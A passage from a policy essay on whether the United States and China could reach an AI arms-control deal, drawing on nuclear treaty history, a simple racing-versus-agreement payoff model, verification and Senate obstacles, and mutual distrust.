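Panda thinks it would be a "tall task" to find an AI equivalent of the NPT's bargain that satisfied the leading countries, those close behind them and everyone else. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues expect no broad agreement until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

Limits on American and Soviet missiles rested partly on rough equality, since neither country could hope to win a nuclear war. In AI, the balance between the United States and China depends on the measure. Chinese companies' models are only a few months behind American ones in quality, according to the former State Department official Seth Center in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026). But American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about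 10 percent, according to an article in Foreign Affairs.

Some Americans hope to make that advantage permanent. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) argued that the right national project could give the United States a "decisive – possibly permanent – advantage". It also warned that China had probably penetrated every leading American AI company, in which case the lead might be worth little.

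A simple calculation shows how the hope of winning affects the chances of a deal. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 points to a country and losing it costs 100, while a disaster caused by uncontrolled AI costs each country 1,000. If p is a country's chance of winning and r is the chance that the race ends in disaster, racing is worth

(1 − r)(200p − 100) − 1,000r

If the United States has an 80 percent chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 2 percent, racing is worth about 39 points to the United States and about −79 to China, which has a 20 percent chance of winning. Both would therefore gain from any agreement worth between 39 and 79 points to the United States and minus the same amount to China. Such an agreement would have to keep the United States ahead. The United States would prefer equal terms, worth zero to each side, to racing only if it believed the risk of disaster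 was above about 6 percent.

Now suppose Beijing believes its chance of winning is 50 percent. It would then concede no more than 20 points, while Washington would still insist on gaining at least 39, so no deal would be possible. If both put the risk of disaster at 5 percent, a deal becomes possible again, because Washington would settle for 7 points and Beijing would concede up to 50. The figures are invented, but they show why equality isn't strictly necessary, since rivals who disagree about who is winning can still reach a deal if both fear the same disaster enough.

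### Prospects for a US-China treaty

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who wrote the superintelligence report and run a company called Gladstone AI, have since interviewed leading arms control negotiators. On Liron Shapira's podcast, they said they had concluded that there will be no US-China AI treaty if present conditions continue. Jeremie Harris said this is because the Senate would have to approve it and nobody can yet confirm with confidence that China has stopped. He expects a deadly AI accident to bring Trump and Xi together, and imagines a month-long power cut that kills two million people. The brothers want the United States to have tools for enforcing a deal ready before then.

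The Senate is a bigger obstacle to a treaty than to other kinds of agreement. The 1972 freeze on missile launchers needed only ordinary majorities in Congress, and George H. W. Bush's 1991 nuclear cuts needed no vote. But a later president can more easily abandon an agreement that isn't a treaty, as Trump did with the Iran agreement. The lack of reliable verification would affect any limit, whatever its legal form.

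Some American opponents of an AI treaty expect China to cheat. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it. It also says China favours AI arms control because slowing everyone else would help it catch up. R Street supports talks but opposes signing any agreement. It objects to the Treasury leading the talks because it fears that finance officials will want binding commitments to announce at a summit.

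Expecting a rival to cheat is a reason to demand inspections. The United States expected Soviet cheating too, so START included detailed checks. The claim that Beijing wants a treaty in order to slow the United States also fits badly with the two governments' first official AI talks, held in Geneva in 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese delegates dismissed American fears of runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls.

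Chinese officials seem to distrust American proposals to limit AI. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said they see any such proposal "as being a trap". A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another way to contain the country's technology, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown and also wanted tighter limits on Chinese access to chips and chip-making equipment. Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* reported that Chinese state media called the slowdown a ploy.

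China takes a similar position on nuclear weapons. The Star's *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement* (2026) reports that China refuses to join limits with the United States and Russia, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. The arms control specialist Tong Zhao, quoted in *MAD problem*, says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior party. This suggests that Beijing would become more open to limits as it caught up, though Washington might then be even less willing to let China overtake it.

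Others think that a shared fear of losing control could be enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research. It would also track chips, because its members would not trust each other. RealClearWire's opinion article *The AI Deal of the Century* (2025) argues that the AI systems themselves might win an uncontrolled race. The Center for American Progress expected no treaty from the September talks but wanted the two governments to discuss loss of control explicitly.

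This fear seems to be growing in China. Center said that more Chinese researchers take the risks seriously than in 2024, and that the country's leaders speak about them a little more openly. Chinese researchers' monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to the research group Concordia AI. Yet only five of China's ten leading developers had reported safety test results with any release in the previous year. Scientists' concern also doesn't commit their government to act. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, said in the Hindustan Times article that concrete joint steps might need "some accident or crisis".

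A full treaty therefore looks unlikely soon, and narrow agreements look more realistic. In November 2024, a few months after the failed Geneva talks, the United States and China agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. The Korea Times article recommends aiming for enough openness that neither side can use suspicion as an excuse to speed up. IFP, an American think tank, proposes using talks between the two countries to prepare verification measures for a later agreement.

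### Few cases and no second run of history

Nuclear history offers very few cases to draw lessons from. Most involve the same two superpowers, so the treaties are not independent tests of what works. Historians also can't test how a different American plan would have fared in 1946. Hatz notes both problems, along with possible biases in the surviving records.

No nuclear war has occurred in the 77 years since the Soviet Union's first test. If the risk of such a war had been 1 percent every year, the chance of avoiding one for all 77 years would still have been 0.99^77, or about 46 percent. At 3 percent a year, it would have been about 10 percent. This record is therefore compatible with either a fairly safe system or a dangerous one that was lucky. Panda and LaRoche similarly complain that the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI credits nuclear governance with successes that scholars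 still dispute.

Writers can also choose the cases that suit them. Horowitz and Kahn prefer the international bodies for civil aviation and telecommunications as models. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* recommends looking at how states handled earlier information technologies. Aviation is an encouraging example because every country wants foreign planes to land safely, but that shared interest makes it a weak guide to governing rivals who think they are racing for dominance.

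The claim that a nuclear scare leads to arms control also needs qualifying. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow achieved nothing substantive before the Cuban missile crisis, and that China is sceptical of arms control partly because it never had such a scare. But both superpowers had signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, which banned nuclear explosions on that continent and allowed inspections. China did have a scare in 1969, when border fighting with the Soviet Union led to hints of a Soviet nuclear strike and Chinese leaders left Beijing in fear of an attack, but it did not join the NPT until 1992.
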